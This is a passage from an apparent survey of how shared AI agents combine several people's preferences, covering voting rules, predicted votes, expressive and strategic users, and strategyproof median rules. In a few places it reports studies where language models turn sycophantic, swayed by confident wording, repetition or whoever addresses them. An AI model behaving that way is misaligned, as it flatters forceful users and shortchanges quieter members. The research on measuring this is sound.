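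The agent could ask Ben whether he likes spicy food. If it then picks X when he does and Y when he doesn't, the expected minimum rises from 4 to 4.5 and the best expected total from 10 to 11. Whether this gain justifies interrupting dinner plans depends on how annoying the question is.

### Virtual democracy

Some researchers have replaced voting entirely with predictions. In virtual democracy, developers train a model of each person's preferences on that person's earlier choices. When a new decision comes up, the system counts the models' predictions as votes.

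Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, applied this to accidents involving self-driving cars. They used 18,254,285 choices that 1,303,778 people had made on Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a car with failed brakes should spare. Each option has a list of features $x$, such as the number and ages of the victims, and each person $i$ has a list of weights $b_i$. The probability that the person prefers $x$ to $y$ is

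$$\Phi\big(b_i \cdot (x-y)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A car can't consult 1.3 million models in a split second, so the system averages everyone's weights into one summary model in advance.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, with this summary as the input, the option with the highest typical utility wins or ties under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up someone's ranking. These rules include plurality, Borda and Copeland.

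The averaging is itself a choice of rule. It is a form of profile merging, so it doesn't keep the separate preferences that the least misery rule needs. It also gives some people more influence than others. Because the model assumes the same amount of randomness for everyone, it gives larger weights to a person who chooses very consistently than to someone who wavers, so the consistent person counts for more in the average.

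Averaging people's weights respects unanimity, because if everyone's weights favour $x$ over $y$, the average does too. Fitting one model to everyone's pooled choices can violate unanimity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation with two groups of voters, 60% and 40% of the population, who disagreed about a lot but agreed that one particular option was better than another. As the number of comparisons grew, the share of runs in which the pooled model reversed this shared ranking rose to 100%, because the model fitted a single set of weights to both groups.

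### Why Borda withstands prediction errors

A small organisation can keep the individual models. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with a non-profit that decides which charity receives each donation of food. They collected about 100 comparisons from each of its donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. The resulting models predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly. For each donation, the system predicts how each person would rank hundreds of possible recipients and combines the rankings with a voting rule.

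Kahng and colleagues wanted a rule that would usually give the same result from predicted rankings as from the true ones. They assumed that a predicted ranking is less likely the more pairs of options it puts in the wrong order. Its probability is proportional to $\phi^{d}$, where $d$ is the number of such pairs and $\phi$ is between 0 and 1, with larger values meaning noisier predictions. Under this assumption, a model often swaps adjacent options in someone's ranking but rarely swaps their first choice with their last.

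Errors between closely ranked options are a serious problem for rules based on majorities. Suppose 100 voters rank ten charities. Sixty rank a shelter first and a food pantry second, while forty rank the pantry first and the shelter last. The shelter should win 60 to 40 against the pantry. If the model correctly orders options that are next to each other in a voter's ranking 80% of the time, it will predict that only about 48 of the sixty prefer the shelter. It will get almost all of the other forty right, so the pantry wins by about 52 to 48. Kahng and colleagues proved that every rule in a large family, including Copeland and the Schulze method, can reverse two options in this way even when the true majorities are large. Adding more voters doesn't help, because the errors favour the same option and so don't cancel out.

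Borda is more stable because swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes each one's score by only one point. In the example, the pantry's true average is 8.4 points and the shelter's is 5.4, and a few swaps can't close that gap. Kahng and colleagues proved that if two options' true average scores are far enough apart, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order falls exponentially with the number of voters. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, reversals became rarer as the gap grew, and there were none at the three lowest noise levels.

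Borda's stability doesn't guarantee the right winner. In the example, it picks the pantry even with perfect information, although most voters prefer the shelter. For someone who thinks the majority's favourite should win, Borda would consistently give the wrong answer here.

It is also unclear how much this helps a family, because with three members, one badly predicted ranking is a third of the vote. Kahng and colleagues also assumed that errors about different people are independent. If one language model predicts everybody's tastes and tends to overrate popular films, it will make the same mistake for John, Adam and Mary.

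Other theoretical support for Borda has similar limits. In *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, Heilman (2022) conjectured that Borda best preserves an election's result when votes are randomly corrupted, among fair rules that never elect an option that loses to every other head to head. The conjecture assumes that no single voter has much influence, which excludes small households. Heilman proved it for three candidates when the corrupted votes are almost unrelated to the originals, but an agent that predicted votes that badly would be useless.

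### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, also predicts votes, but on statements it writes itself. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five. The groups discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

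Each person writes a short opinion in private. One language model uses these opinions to write many candidate statements for the whole group. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The members then see the highest-ranked statements, rank them themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses these criticisms to produce a revised set of statements, and the members vote again.

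Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups, each with one participant chosen at random to mediate. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus if the group preferred their statement. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

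This doesn't show how accurate the predicted votes were, because the system might have won by writing better statements. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay by members of the team, gives more direct evidence. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed the statements. The essay also reports that the ranking model, a fine-tuned version of an old and fairly small language model, did better than a much larger general-purpose one, so training on people's actual rankings seems to have mattered more than size.

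The team chose to combine rankings because an earlier version combined utilities, which required assuming that the strength of different people's preferences could be compared. The essay also warns that people could exploit such a system by exaggerating their preferences. Because the newer system combines rankings instead, it is subject to the kind of loss that distortion measures.

The choice of voting rule involves another tradeoff. The essay gives the Schulze method as an example of the rule used, and Kahng and colleagues found this method vulnerable to prediction errors. But a language model that writes 32 candidates will produce several near-copies, and the team wanted a rule whose result wouldn't change because of them. Borda lacks this property. In the earlier example, the thriller beats the comedy by two votes to one when they are the only options, but the comedy wins under Borda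 once its two sequels join the list. An agent that writes its own options could therefore change the winner by producing more versions of one idea.

The essay recommends that such systems keep a range of possible preferences for each person instead of a single best guess, and ask for more information when unsure. It also raises the concern that predictions will be less accurate for people who express themselves less clearly or in non-standard English. No voting rule can fully correct for that, because it would be combining the wrong votes.

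*Generative Social Choice* (2023) also moves beyond a fixed list of options, but its aim is to select a set of statements that represents opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. This would suit a family planning a week of meals better than one choosing tonight's film, since different meals can suit different tastes.

### Newer evidence on predicted votes

The Habermas Machine requires people to write their own opinions and vote. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. On its public website, an AI agent interviews each user and writes a memory of their views. The agent can then join discussions in the user's absence, writing an opinion, proposing statements and ranking everyone's proposals. The platform combines the rankings with the Schulze method. When a new proposal arrives, the platform places it in the middle of each existing ranking until the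 agent that made the ranking next reviews it.

Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic. Their average similarity within a discussion was 0.745, compared with 0.649 for the interview-based opinions, on a scale where 1 means identical. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Longer memories of a user didn't lead to more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions were based on topic interviews, and users who completed an interview may differ from the rest, but the pattern suggests that the language model was filling gaps with its default views. Voting doesn't cancel out errors that agents share in this way.

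In a public consultation, thousands of people may submit proposals, and nobody can vote on them all, so platforms predict the missing votes. In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) compared several prediction methods on 14 consultations. They hid some of the real votes, measured how well each method predicted them, and checked whether the predictions preserved each proposal's overall level of support.

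Differences in accuracy explained only about 5% of the variation in how well methods preserved approval rates. The most accurate method, a neural network that treats votes as links between people and proposals, ranked fifth at preserving approval rates. In the three consultations with data on age, gender or politics, the researchers also identified the group whose support each method got most wrong on each proposal. Even for the best method, the error for that group averaged 21.7 percentage points. Some of this error is probably due to chance, since each group would have had few hidden votes on any one proposal.

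One likely reason is that these methods record each missing vote as a yes or no. Suppose an agent estimates that each of three people has a 60% chance of liking a film. If it rounds these to three yeses, it will conclude that everyone likes the film. The expected number of yeses is 1.8, and if the chances are independent, the probability that all three like it is only 22%. An agent can avoid this mistake by keeping the probabilities and adding them up, although that won't help if the probabilities are wrong. In the study, more votes from each person improved accuracy but left the errors in overall approval rates largely unchanged.

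### A predicted vote is not consent

Even if an AI agent predicts Mary's vote perfectly, she has not cast that vote. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that this is a reason not to use inferred preferences to make binding political decisions.

Revel and Pénigaud argue that people can't give informed consent to a procedure they don't understand. Everyone can see how a show of hands works and that each hand counts once, but people can't check in the same way that a language model has treated them equally. Voters also share control over the result and can hold officials responsible for what they do with it, they argue, whereas a model has no stake in its decision and can't answer for it. Revel and Pénigaud also doubt that there is always a settled preference to predict, because people form many of their views while deciding. They would use these systems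 to help a group discover what its members might agree on, and leave the decision to the members.

One reply is that people can consent to the procedure in advance. Mary might be glad to let the agent guess her taste in music so she never has to answer questions about it. That is reasonable if she knows what the agent is doing and can easily stop it. The reply is weaker if John set up the device and Mary has never seen the settings.

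Some designers rely on people to correct the predictions afterwards. On Habermolt, users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them something it has done. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may not have looked, so it would be hard to treat the lack of revisions as approval. Low and colleagues see the low revision rate as a problem.

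The strongest argument for predicting votes is that an absent person may otherwise have no vote. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) describes a system for repeated votes that uses the options each voter approved in the past to estimate how much they care about features such as cost. When someone is absent, the system predicts which options they would approve and counts those as their votes. If Mary is on a flight while the others book a holiday, a guess based on her past choices is probably better for her than being left out. But this doesn't justify guessing when she is in the chat and could answer.

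Revel and Pénigaud's argument is also weaker for a small group sharing an agent than for a government, which can compel people to obey. Adam can leave the room or ask for another film. The agent can reasonably act on predictions when a choice has low stakes and is easy to reverse, such as the next song. For a non-refundable holiday, it can use its predictions to draw up a shortlist, as the Habermas Machine does with its statements, and then ask John, Adam and Mary to vote.

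## How expressive users come to dominate

An agent can give some members more say than others even if nobody decided that it should. An expressive user is a member who gives the agent more evidence of their preferences than the others do, or more emphatic evidence. Suppose John rates every film he watches and presses for thrillers in the chat, while Mary writes "fine with me". If the agent pools everyone's records, John gains influence because most of them are his. If it keeps separate profiles, he still gains influence because it can estimate his tastes more confidently than hers. A language model reading the chat may also give John's wishes more weight because he writes firmly or wrote first. Mary may have written "fine with me" only because John had already made his wishes clear.

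### Pooled profiles

Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing between two restaurants, X and Y. Ana prefers X by 2 points and Ben prefers Y by 3, so Y gives the larger total. The agent has 20 observations of Ana's preference and 2 of Ben's, and each person's observations happen to average out at the true figure. If the agent keeps all 22 in one profile, the average preference for X is

$$\frac{20 \times 2 - 2 \times 3}{22} \approx 1.5$$

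Ana has supplied ten times as much evidence as Ben, so she counts ten times as much, and X wins easily.

In *Top-N recommendation for shared accounts* (2015), Verstrepen and Goethals describe a version of this that they call the dominance problem, in which all the recommended items suit only some of an account's users and at least one user gets no suitable recommendations. They worked with accounts that record which items were chosen, but not ratings or who chose each item. A standard recommender for such data scores a new item by adding up its similarity to every item in the record.

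Suppose the record holds eight thrillers that John chose and two musicals that Mary chose. A new thriller has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the eight, and a new musical has a similarity of 0.9 to each of the two. The thriller scores 4.0 and the musical 1.8, although the musical is the better match for Mary. If there are plenty of unseen thrillers, they will fill the list.

Verstrepen and Goethals score each candidate against the part of the record that best supports it, and adjust for the size of that part. Dividing by the square root of the number of items in it, for example, would bring the scores to 1.4 and 1.3. Their method then builds the list so that its items together account for the whole record. Once the list includes one thriller, it accounts for John's choices, and the musical can come next. They report advantages over the standard recommender on several datasets. The method takes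 little computation because it doesn't need to identify Mary, but the household still has to pick one film from a list with something for everyone.

Pooled records can also affect people outside the household. *Revealing, Analyzing, and Mitigating the Adverse Impact of Shared Accounts* (Jing, Lian and Wang) points out that a shared account creates false associations between items that different people chose. A recommender that learns from John and Mary's account may link thrillers with musicals, and recommend musicals to a thriller fan who lives alone.

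### Unequal evidence in separate profiles

Giving Ana and Ben separate profiles removes the ten-to-one ratio, but shrinkage still favours Ana. Suppose people on average have no preference between X and Y, and $\lambda$ is 5. The agent estimates Ana's preference for X as $\tfrac{20}{25} \times 2 = 1.6$ and Ben's preference for Y as $\tfrac{2}{7} \times 3 = 0.86$, so it chooses X even though Y is better in total.

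The additive rule gave both people a weight of one, but the estimates have brought in weights of their own. If $d_i$ is the average preference that the agent has observed for person $i$, counted as positive for X and negative for Y, the agent in effect chooses by the sign of

$$\sum_i \frac{n_i}{n_i + \lambda}\, d_i$$

Separate profiles do help, because Ana's weight of 0.8 is less than three times Ben's 0.29. With two observations of each person, the estimates would be 0.57 for Ana and 0.86 for Ben, and Y would win. If Ana's evidence stays as it is, Ben's estimate will reach 1.64 and overtake hers once there are six observations of him.

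Clearer evidence has the same effect as more evidence. Suppose the agent has five observations of each person, but Ana's are explicit ratings, which warrant a $\lambda$ of 1, and Ben's are guesses from how long he stayed at each restaurant, which warrant a $\lambda$ of 10. The estimates are then 1.67 for Ana and 1.0 for Ben, and X wins again.

How much Ben loses also depends on how typical he is, because the agent starts from what most people prefer. If most people prefer Y by 1 point, the agent estimates his preference for Y at 1.57, but if most prefer X by 1 point, it estimates only 0.14. Quiet members with unusual tastes therefore lose most, while those with common tastes may barely notice the problem because the agent's default already suits them.

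### Is it enough to make the best guess?

A developer could defend the choice of X because the agent can't tell from two observations averaging 3 that Ben's true preference is 3. If the assumptions behind the shrinkage formula hold, people with two observations averaging 3 have an average true preference of 0.86. On that evidence, X has the larger expected total utility, and an agent that always gave people like Ben extra weight would do worse on average.

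The argument is correct as far as it goes, but it concerns the total, and the same person can pay for the agent's ignorance every time. Suppose Ana and Ben choose between a new pair of restaurants every week. Their preferences are independent and equally strong on average, and each week the agent gets 20 observations from Ana and 2 from Ben. If everything follows a normal distribution, the chance that the agent picks the restaurant person $i$ prefers is

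$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r_i}{\sqrt{r_A + r_B}}, \qquad r_i = \frac{n_i}{n_i+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 5$, Ana gets her preferred restaurant 78% of the time and Ben gets his 59% of the time. If the agent knew both their preferences perfectly, each would get their preferred restaurant 75% of the time. Ana therefore does slightly better than she would under perfect knowledge, and only Ben is worse off because of what the agent doesn't know about him.

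The defence also assumes that how much people say is unrelated to what they want. If Ben speaks up only when he cares a lot, the agent should apply less shrinkage to his two messages than to two of Ana's. If he went quiet because his suggestions kept losing, the agent partly caused the shortage of evidence, and every visit to X adds to the record of what Ana enjoys. The agent could also have reduced the shortage by asking Ben what he wanted.

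### Wording, repetition and order

A language model that reads a chat has no explicit $n$ or $\lambda$, so it is harder to tell how much weight it gives each speaker. Yang and colleagues warned of favouritism towards assertive or frequent speakers but didn't measure it. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models as legal decision tools, notes that earlier work on persuading models has typically involved one person and a model, with no opposing party. The evidence below comes mostly from chats with one user and from summaries of public debates, so it bears on group chats only indirectly.

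Firm wording does seem to sway models. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) tested how far challenges moved four models from their positions. When the evidence in a challenge was weak, presenting it with more authority produced a larger shift. The models differed a lot, and the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, was the easiest to persuade, so a developer can't assume that a bigger model will be harder to persuade.

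Hesitant wording may have the opposite effect. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 models summarise the opinions of 1,000 Americans on tariffs, and of another 1,000 on how AI had changed their lives. A model trained on human ratings then scored, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each person. Scores were up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI for people who thought their view differed from most Americans'. Scores for randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002.

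Many of these self-described outsiders had fairly ordinary opinions. They tended to write with less confidence or clarity, and the researchers think this made them easier to overlook. That is plausible, but nobody tested it by rewriting the same opinions in a firmer tone. People whose opinions really were unusual also scored lower, and the two groups hardly overlapped.

Models also become more likely to agree with a user as the conversation goes on. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 models in conversations with simulated users who held a definite view. The share of verdicts that matched the user's view rose over the conversation from 22% to 71% under direct questioning, and from 41% to 78% under indirect questioning. Some of the rise may come from models that start out neutral and later take either side. Even so, if a group assistant behaves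 like this, John can make it more likely to favor thrillers by bringing them up a fifth time.

Whoever addresses the agent may have an advantage too. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent judgments of people's conduct with what the models told those people directly. Models that had judged someone to be in the wrong often avoided telling them so. In a group, the agent might respond more sympathetically to John about his quarrel with Adam because John is the one asking.

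The evidence on speaking order is mixed. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 debates from the European Parliament. They then used another model to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and compared the reconstruction with the original speech. Two Claude models represented early speakers more accurately. Gemma 3 and Phi-4 favoured late speakers and left out many from the middle entirely. Order affected GPT-5 the least.

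Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention made no significant difference to this bias. A longer procedure reduced it in every model by summarising each speech separately, merging the positions, issues, arguments and proposals theme by theme, and then writing the final summary. A group assistant could do the same with each member's messages, though this would take more calls to the model. The procedure didn't remove other gaps, such as the less accurate treatment of speakers of languages other than English.

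By contrast, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no consistent effect of order in the two models it checked, with lists of up to 1,000 comments. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. A summary can represent a comment from the middle of a long list because somebody near the top made the same point, but Cunningham and colleagues required the summary to credit the right speaker. A shared agent needs to know that it was Mary who wanted the comedy, so their result is probably more relevant.

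The order of the options can matter as well as the order of the speakers. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models chose from lists of five hotels, and on average they picked a hotel 3.7 percentage points less often when it was listed fifth than when it was listed first. Most models were nearly neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. If an agent lists restaurants in the order people proposed them, a model with that bias would favour whoever made the first suggestion. Shuffling the list before giving it to the model takes almost no effort.

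None of these experiments isolates the effect of one member writing more than another in a shared chat. A developer could test this by giving a model two versions of the same group conversation, keeping Ana's and Ben's preferences the same but swapping their writing styles in the second. If the model picks the restaurant preferred by the more expressive writer both times, it is responding to expressiveness.

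### Influence over what others say

So far, Ben has said little or spoken hesitantly, but the agent's evidence about him has been accurate. An expressive user can also make the evidence about others wrong by changing what they say. If Ana proposes X and Ben replies "sure", the agent may record two people in favour of X. Giving Ben more weight would then only strengthen the case for X.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studied this kind of influence by having people and language-model agents choose from 48 songs. Choices became more concentrated when participants could see how many others had recommended each song. But in the condition with the strongest influence, the list was also sorted from most to least popular. Participants who chose on their own from a randomly ordered list tended to favour certain positions, people more so than AI agents.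 Part of the apparent herding may therefore have been people picking from the top of the list.

Both explanations suggest that a shared agent should collect each person's preferences before showing them anyone else's, because an early suggestion is both visible to everyone and considered first. The Habermas Machine does this by asking people to write their opinions in private.

### The case for weighting assertive members

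Some designers of group recommenders have deliberately given assertive people more weight. Recio-García and colleagues (2009), in *Personality Aware Recommendations to Groups*, used a questionnaire to measure how assertive and how cooperative a person is in a conflict. Their film recommender gave assertive people more influence and accommodating people less. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues (2013), in *Social Factors in Group Recommender Systems*, also accounted for how much members trust one another, since people are more easily swayed by a close friend.

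They reason that groups argue before they decide, and that forceful people tend to win. A recommender that imitates this process should predict the group's choice better and spare its members the argument. If the household will end up watching John's thriller anyway, suggesting a comedy may start a quarrel. The weights are also explicit, so a group can inspect them and object, which it can't do when weights arise from unequal data.

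Predicting what a group would choose is a reasonable aim for a travel website that wants the group to accept its suggestion, but it is a weaker reason to weight some people more heavily when an agent acts directly. If a smart speaker plays music without any discussion, giving John more weight treats him as the winner of an argument that never happened. Accurate prediction may not even require unequal weights. In the study of travel groups by Emamgholizadeh and colleagues, a plain average was the most accurate of the fixed rules, although they didn't test it against rules that use personality.

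Personality weights can also count assertiveness twice. Ana's 20 observations already give her estimate almost three times the weight of Ben's. If she also scores as assertive and the agent doubles her weight, her preference for X counts as 3.2 against his 0.86. A designer who wants personality weights should first correct for the unequal evidence. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues included a memory of past recommendations so that members who had lost out could do better later.

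### What the remedies cost

The table roughly compares the remedies using Ana and Ben's weekly choice. It shows how often each of them gets the restaurant they prefer. The last column gives their combined gain over a random choice, as a percentage of the gain under perfect knowledge.

| Approach | Ana | Ben | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| One pooled profile | 84% | 53% | 69% |
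| Separate profiles | 78% | 59% | 74% |
| Separate profiles, at most 2 observations each | 62% | 62% | 53% |
| Separate profiles, equal influence | 72% | 62% | 71% |
| Separate profiles, 4 more observations of Ben | 74% | 66% | 82% |

The figures depend on the assumptions, especially that Ana and Ben care equally and that every observation is equally informative.

**One profile per person** improves on pooling both for Ben and in total. The difficulty is working out which person each piece of evidence came from. Zhang and colleagues showed that a system could flag about 70% of shared accounts from ratings alone, but 40% of the accounts it flagged had only one user, whose tastes it would then split in two. Separate log-ins avoid that error, but people may keep sharing one account if providers give secondary accounts fewer features. Yang, Sarkhel and colleagues point out in *Personalized Video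 Recommendations for Shared Accounts* that the system also has to recognise who is using it when it makes a recommendation.

An agent that keeps a separate profile for each person can still use some of what it learns from one person to help another. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes a memory system called ShareMem that shares practical experience between users, such as how to complete a task, but stores each person's preferences separately. In a household, the agent could learn from John how to book a table, then book one for someone else without applying John's taste in food.

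**Capping the evidence** makes Ana and Ben equal mainly by discarding evidence about Ana, who loses sixteen percentage points while Ben gains three. Separate profiles already contain a mild cap, because the weight $n/(n+\lambda)$ never exceeds 1. Another thousand messages would raise Ana's weight from 0.8 to almost 1. Caps are more useful where nothing else limits a talkative member's influence, as in a pooled profile.

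A developer can also limit what the agent delivers without changing the evidence it uses. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a recommender that limits how often it serves each of a user's interests. In a six-day randomised comparison, tracking this frequency in real time and adjusting the limits cut by 15.4% a measure of days when one interest flooded the recommendations. The competing interests were all within one person's profile, but the same method could track how much of a household's playlist comes from each member.

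**Equal influence** means rescaling the estimates so that, over many decisions, Ben's vary as much as Ana's. It helps Ben as much as the cap does and does far less harm, because the agent still uses all of Ana's evidence. It has the same drawbacks as other kinds of normalisation, and it doesn't reverse every result. In the original example, Ana still wins, because the rescaled preferences are 1.79 for X and 1.60 for Y.

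When an agent condenses a long discussion into a few opinions, it can require each one to represent about the same number of participants, a rule that *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) discusses. Because the rule counts participants rather than comments, prolific writers can't gain influence by repeating themselves. However, the selection can include several opinions that say much the same thing.

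**Questions aimed at quiet members** do best in the table because they add information instead of discarding or stretching it. Four more observations raise Ben's share to 66% and the combined gain to 82%. Experiments with language models as discussion facilitators suggest such questions can work. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), where groups had to share facts before making a decision, a model facilitator raised the number of distinct facts that the least forthcoming member contributed. The model addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators, 23% of whom never did so.

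However, a facilitator that writes a lot can defeat the purpose. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) studied groups of three dividing money between charities. Facilitation added messages, but they came from the model. Gemini and GPT wrote more and left less room for human messages. Groups with Claude Haiku, which wrote less, talked slightly more among themselves, yet participants liked it least. A developer who picks the facilitator users rate highest could therefore end up with one that keeps Ben quiet.

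The agent also has to choose whom to ask, and message length is a poor guide. In the instructions in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), a participant who replies "ok" or "good with me" is treated as leaving the work to one who writes 50-word paragraphs, and the model is told to ask the brief participant for specific reasons. But Ben may write two words because he agrees, and having to justify that in front of Ana could discourage him from joining the next discussion. The gentler prompt in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) has the model pick someone who hasn't recently contributed anything meaningful and send them a friendly nudge of at most 75 words.

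Even that is long for a dinner. The agent could ask Ben privately whether he prefers X or Y, and how much he would mind the other. If Ana's preference for X is 1.6 and Ben's preference for Y could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 4, his answer could change the choice, so the question is worth a few seconds of his time.

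## How users can signal strategically

Expressive users can gain influence without meaning to. Users can also seek influence deliberately through strategic signalling, which means speaking or acting so that the agent infers a preference that serves them better than their true one would. They may lie about what they want, but misleading actions, such as giving a thumbs-up to a song they dislike, can work just as well.

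### Exaggerated ratings

Suppose Ana and Ben rate two restaurants from 0 to 10. Ana gives X a 6 and Y a 4, and Ben gives X a 3 and Y a 7. The additive rule picks Y. If Ana reports 10 and 0 instead, X wins. She gains 2 points, Ben loses 4, and their true total falls from 11 to 9.

| Ratings reported | Total for X | Total for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 9 | 11 |
| Ana exaggerates | 13 | 7 |
| Both exaggerate | 10 | 10 |

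Ben can protect himself by reporting 0 and 10, which produces a tie. The agent then can't tell that Ben cares twice as much about the choice as Ana does. In a larger group choosing between two options, the additive rule becomes a majority vote once everyone exaggerates like this. An agent could treat every 0 and 10 as a mild preference, but then someone who can't stand a restaurant couldn't say so.

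Giving each person a fixed number of points to divide between the options doesn't prevent exaggeration, because Ana's honest and exaggerated ratings both add up to 10. Range normalisation doesn't help either, since with only two options it has the same effect as everyone exaggerating.

Some other rules make lying easier. To win under the additive rule, Ana has to claim that she prefers X by more than 4 points. Under least misery, she only has to lower her rating of Y from 4 to 2, so that X wins 3 to 2. The same lie works under the Nash rule, where X wins 18 to 14. In a conversation, she could also claim to be allergic to something on Y's menu, and the agent might remove Y from the permitted set before comparing any ratings. Yang and colleagues included a related lie in their tests of chat models, in which users falsely claimed permission to see confidential information.

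Exaggeration can also correct an agent's mistake. In an earlier example, the agent had only two observations of Ben, so it shrank its estimate of his 3-point preference for Y to 0.86 and chose X, although Y was better in total. If Ben had acted as though he preferred Y by 6 points, the agent would have estimated 1.71, more than Ana's 1.6 for X, and chosen Y. An agent that penalised all exaggeration would penalise Ben for compensating for its lack of data.

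### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if no member can ever gain by misrepresenting their preferences. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that very few rules have this property. Their theorem covers rules that meet three conditions:

- The rule picks a single option from the members' rankings, without using chance.
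- Members may rank the options in any order.
- At least three options can win.

Any such rule that is strategyproof must be a dictatorship, meaning it always chooses the same member's favourite among the options that can win.

Arrow's theorem is about whether a group ranking can be consistent when everyone is honest, whereas the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about whether people have a reason to be honest. Using ratings instead of rankings doesn't avoid the problem, because Gibbard's version covers any procedure in which people's actions determine the outcome, including those based on likes, skipped songs and chat messages.

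Each condition suggests a way to prevent manipulation. If there are only two options, majority voting is strategyproof, since voting for the film you like less can only help it win. But the agent would have to narrow the list to two without using the members' preferences, because otherwise they could manipulate that step.

The agent could also use chance, for example by drawing a member's name and following that person's wishes. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only when it decides the outcome. However, the draw ignores everyone else's wishes, so the group might watch a film that one person slightly prefers and two people hate. Gibbard showed in 1978 that allowing chance adds little beyond lotteries of this kind and lotteries between pairs of options.

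The theorem shows only that any other rule leaves at least one situation where somebody can gain by lying, not that people often can. To exploit that situation, a member usually has to know roughly what the others will report. Masthoff gives an example of strategic voting under plurality rule in which John doesn't have to lie. A is one of his three joint favourites, and if he knows that Mary will vote for it, he should too, because their two votes will secure a majority.

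### Median rules

The remaining option is to restrict the preferences people can have. With the thermostat that John, Adam and Mary share, for example, each of them prefers settings closer to their own ideal. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Suppose their ideal temperatures are 18, 20 and 23 degrees.

If the agent sets the thermostat to the average of the temperatures people say they want, it chooses 20.3 degrees. Mary can raise this to her ideal of 23 by claiming to want 31. John can then bring it down to 18 by claiming to want 3. If the agent accepts only claims between 15 and 30, John will claim 15 and Mary 30, which gives 21.7. Adam can get his 20 degrees only by claiming 15 as well. All three have now misreported, so the agent has learned very little about what they want.

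If the agent uses the median instead, it chooses 20 degrees. Mary can't raise this, because 20 is still the middle value whether she claims 23 or 31. Claiming less than 20 could only lower the setting, which she doesn't want. John wants a lower setting but can't get one by misreporting either, and Adam already has his ideal.

The median, 20 degrees, also gives the smallest total discomfort if each person's discomfort grows in proportion to the distance from their ideal. If large gaps are disproportionately unpleasant, the average can be better. The median doesn't depend on how far away the outer members' ideals are, so the setting would still be 20 if Mary's ideal were 28.

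The economist Hervé Moulin worked out in 1980 which other rules have this property. A rule that uses only people's ideal points and treats everyone alike is strategyproof exactly when it takes the median of those points and some fixed values chosen in advance. The fixed values help when only two people share the agent. If only John and Mary are home and the agent takes the midpoint of 18 and 23, either of them can move the result by exaggerating, as with any average. If the agent instead adds a fixed value of 19, perhaps to save energy, the median of 18, 19 and 23 is 19, and neither of them can gain by lying.

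*More Than the Sum of Its Members* (Jameson, 2004) brought nonmanipulable rules to group recommenders. Jameson considered them especially important when members state their preferences explicitly and can't meet face to face. He illustrated some solutions with the Travel Decision Forum, a prototype for groups planning a holiday. A median suits questions whose answers lie on a line, such as how much the group should spend per night, when people want the result to be close to their own answer.

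Using the median rating doesn't make a vote between restaurants strategyproof. Suppose a friend, Cal, joins Ana and Ben and rates both restaurants 8. The median ratings are 6 for X and 7 for Y, so Y wins. If Ana raises her rating of X from 6 to 10, its median becomes 8 and X wins. Ana still has a reason to exaggerate because she wants the group's rating of X to be higher than its rating of Y, not to match her own.

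### Teaching an agent by acting

A member can also mislead an agent through their actions, without reporting anything. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) analyses this possibility for agents that learn by watching people act. An assistance game is a model in which an agent tries to help a person whose preferences it doesn't know. A person who is the only one being helped has no reason to mislead the agent, but when several people share it, each may act misleadingly to make it choose in their favour.

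In one version of the problem, the people act first, and the agent then uses these demonstrations to try to maximise their total utility. If people care little about the demonstrations themselves, Gibbard's theorem applies. Under this theorem, a procedure without chance gives everyone a best strategy, whatever the others do, only if it allows just two outcomes or lets one person decide.

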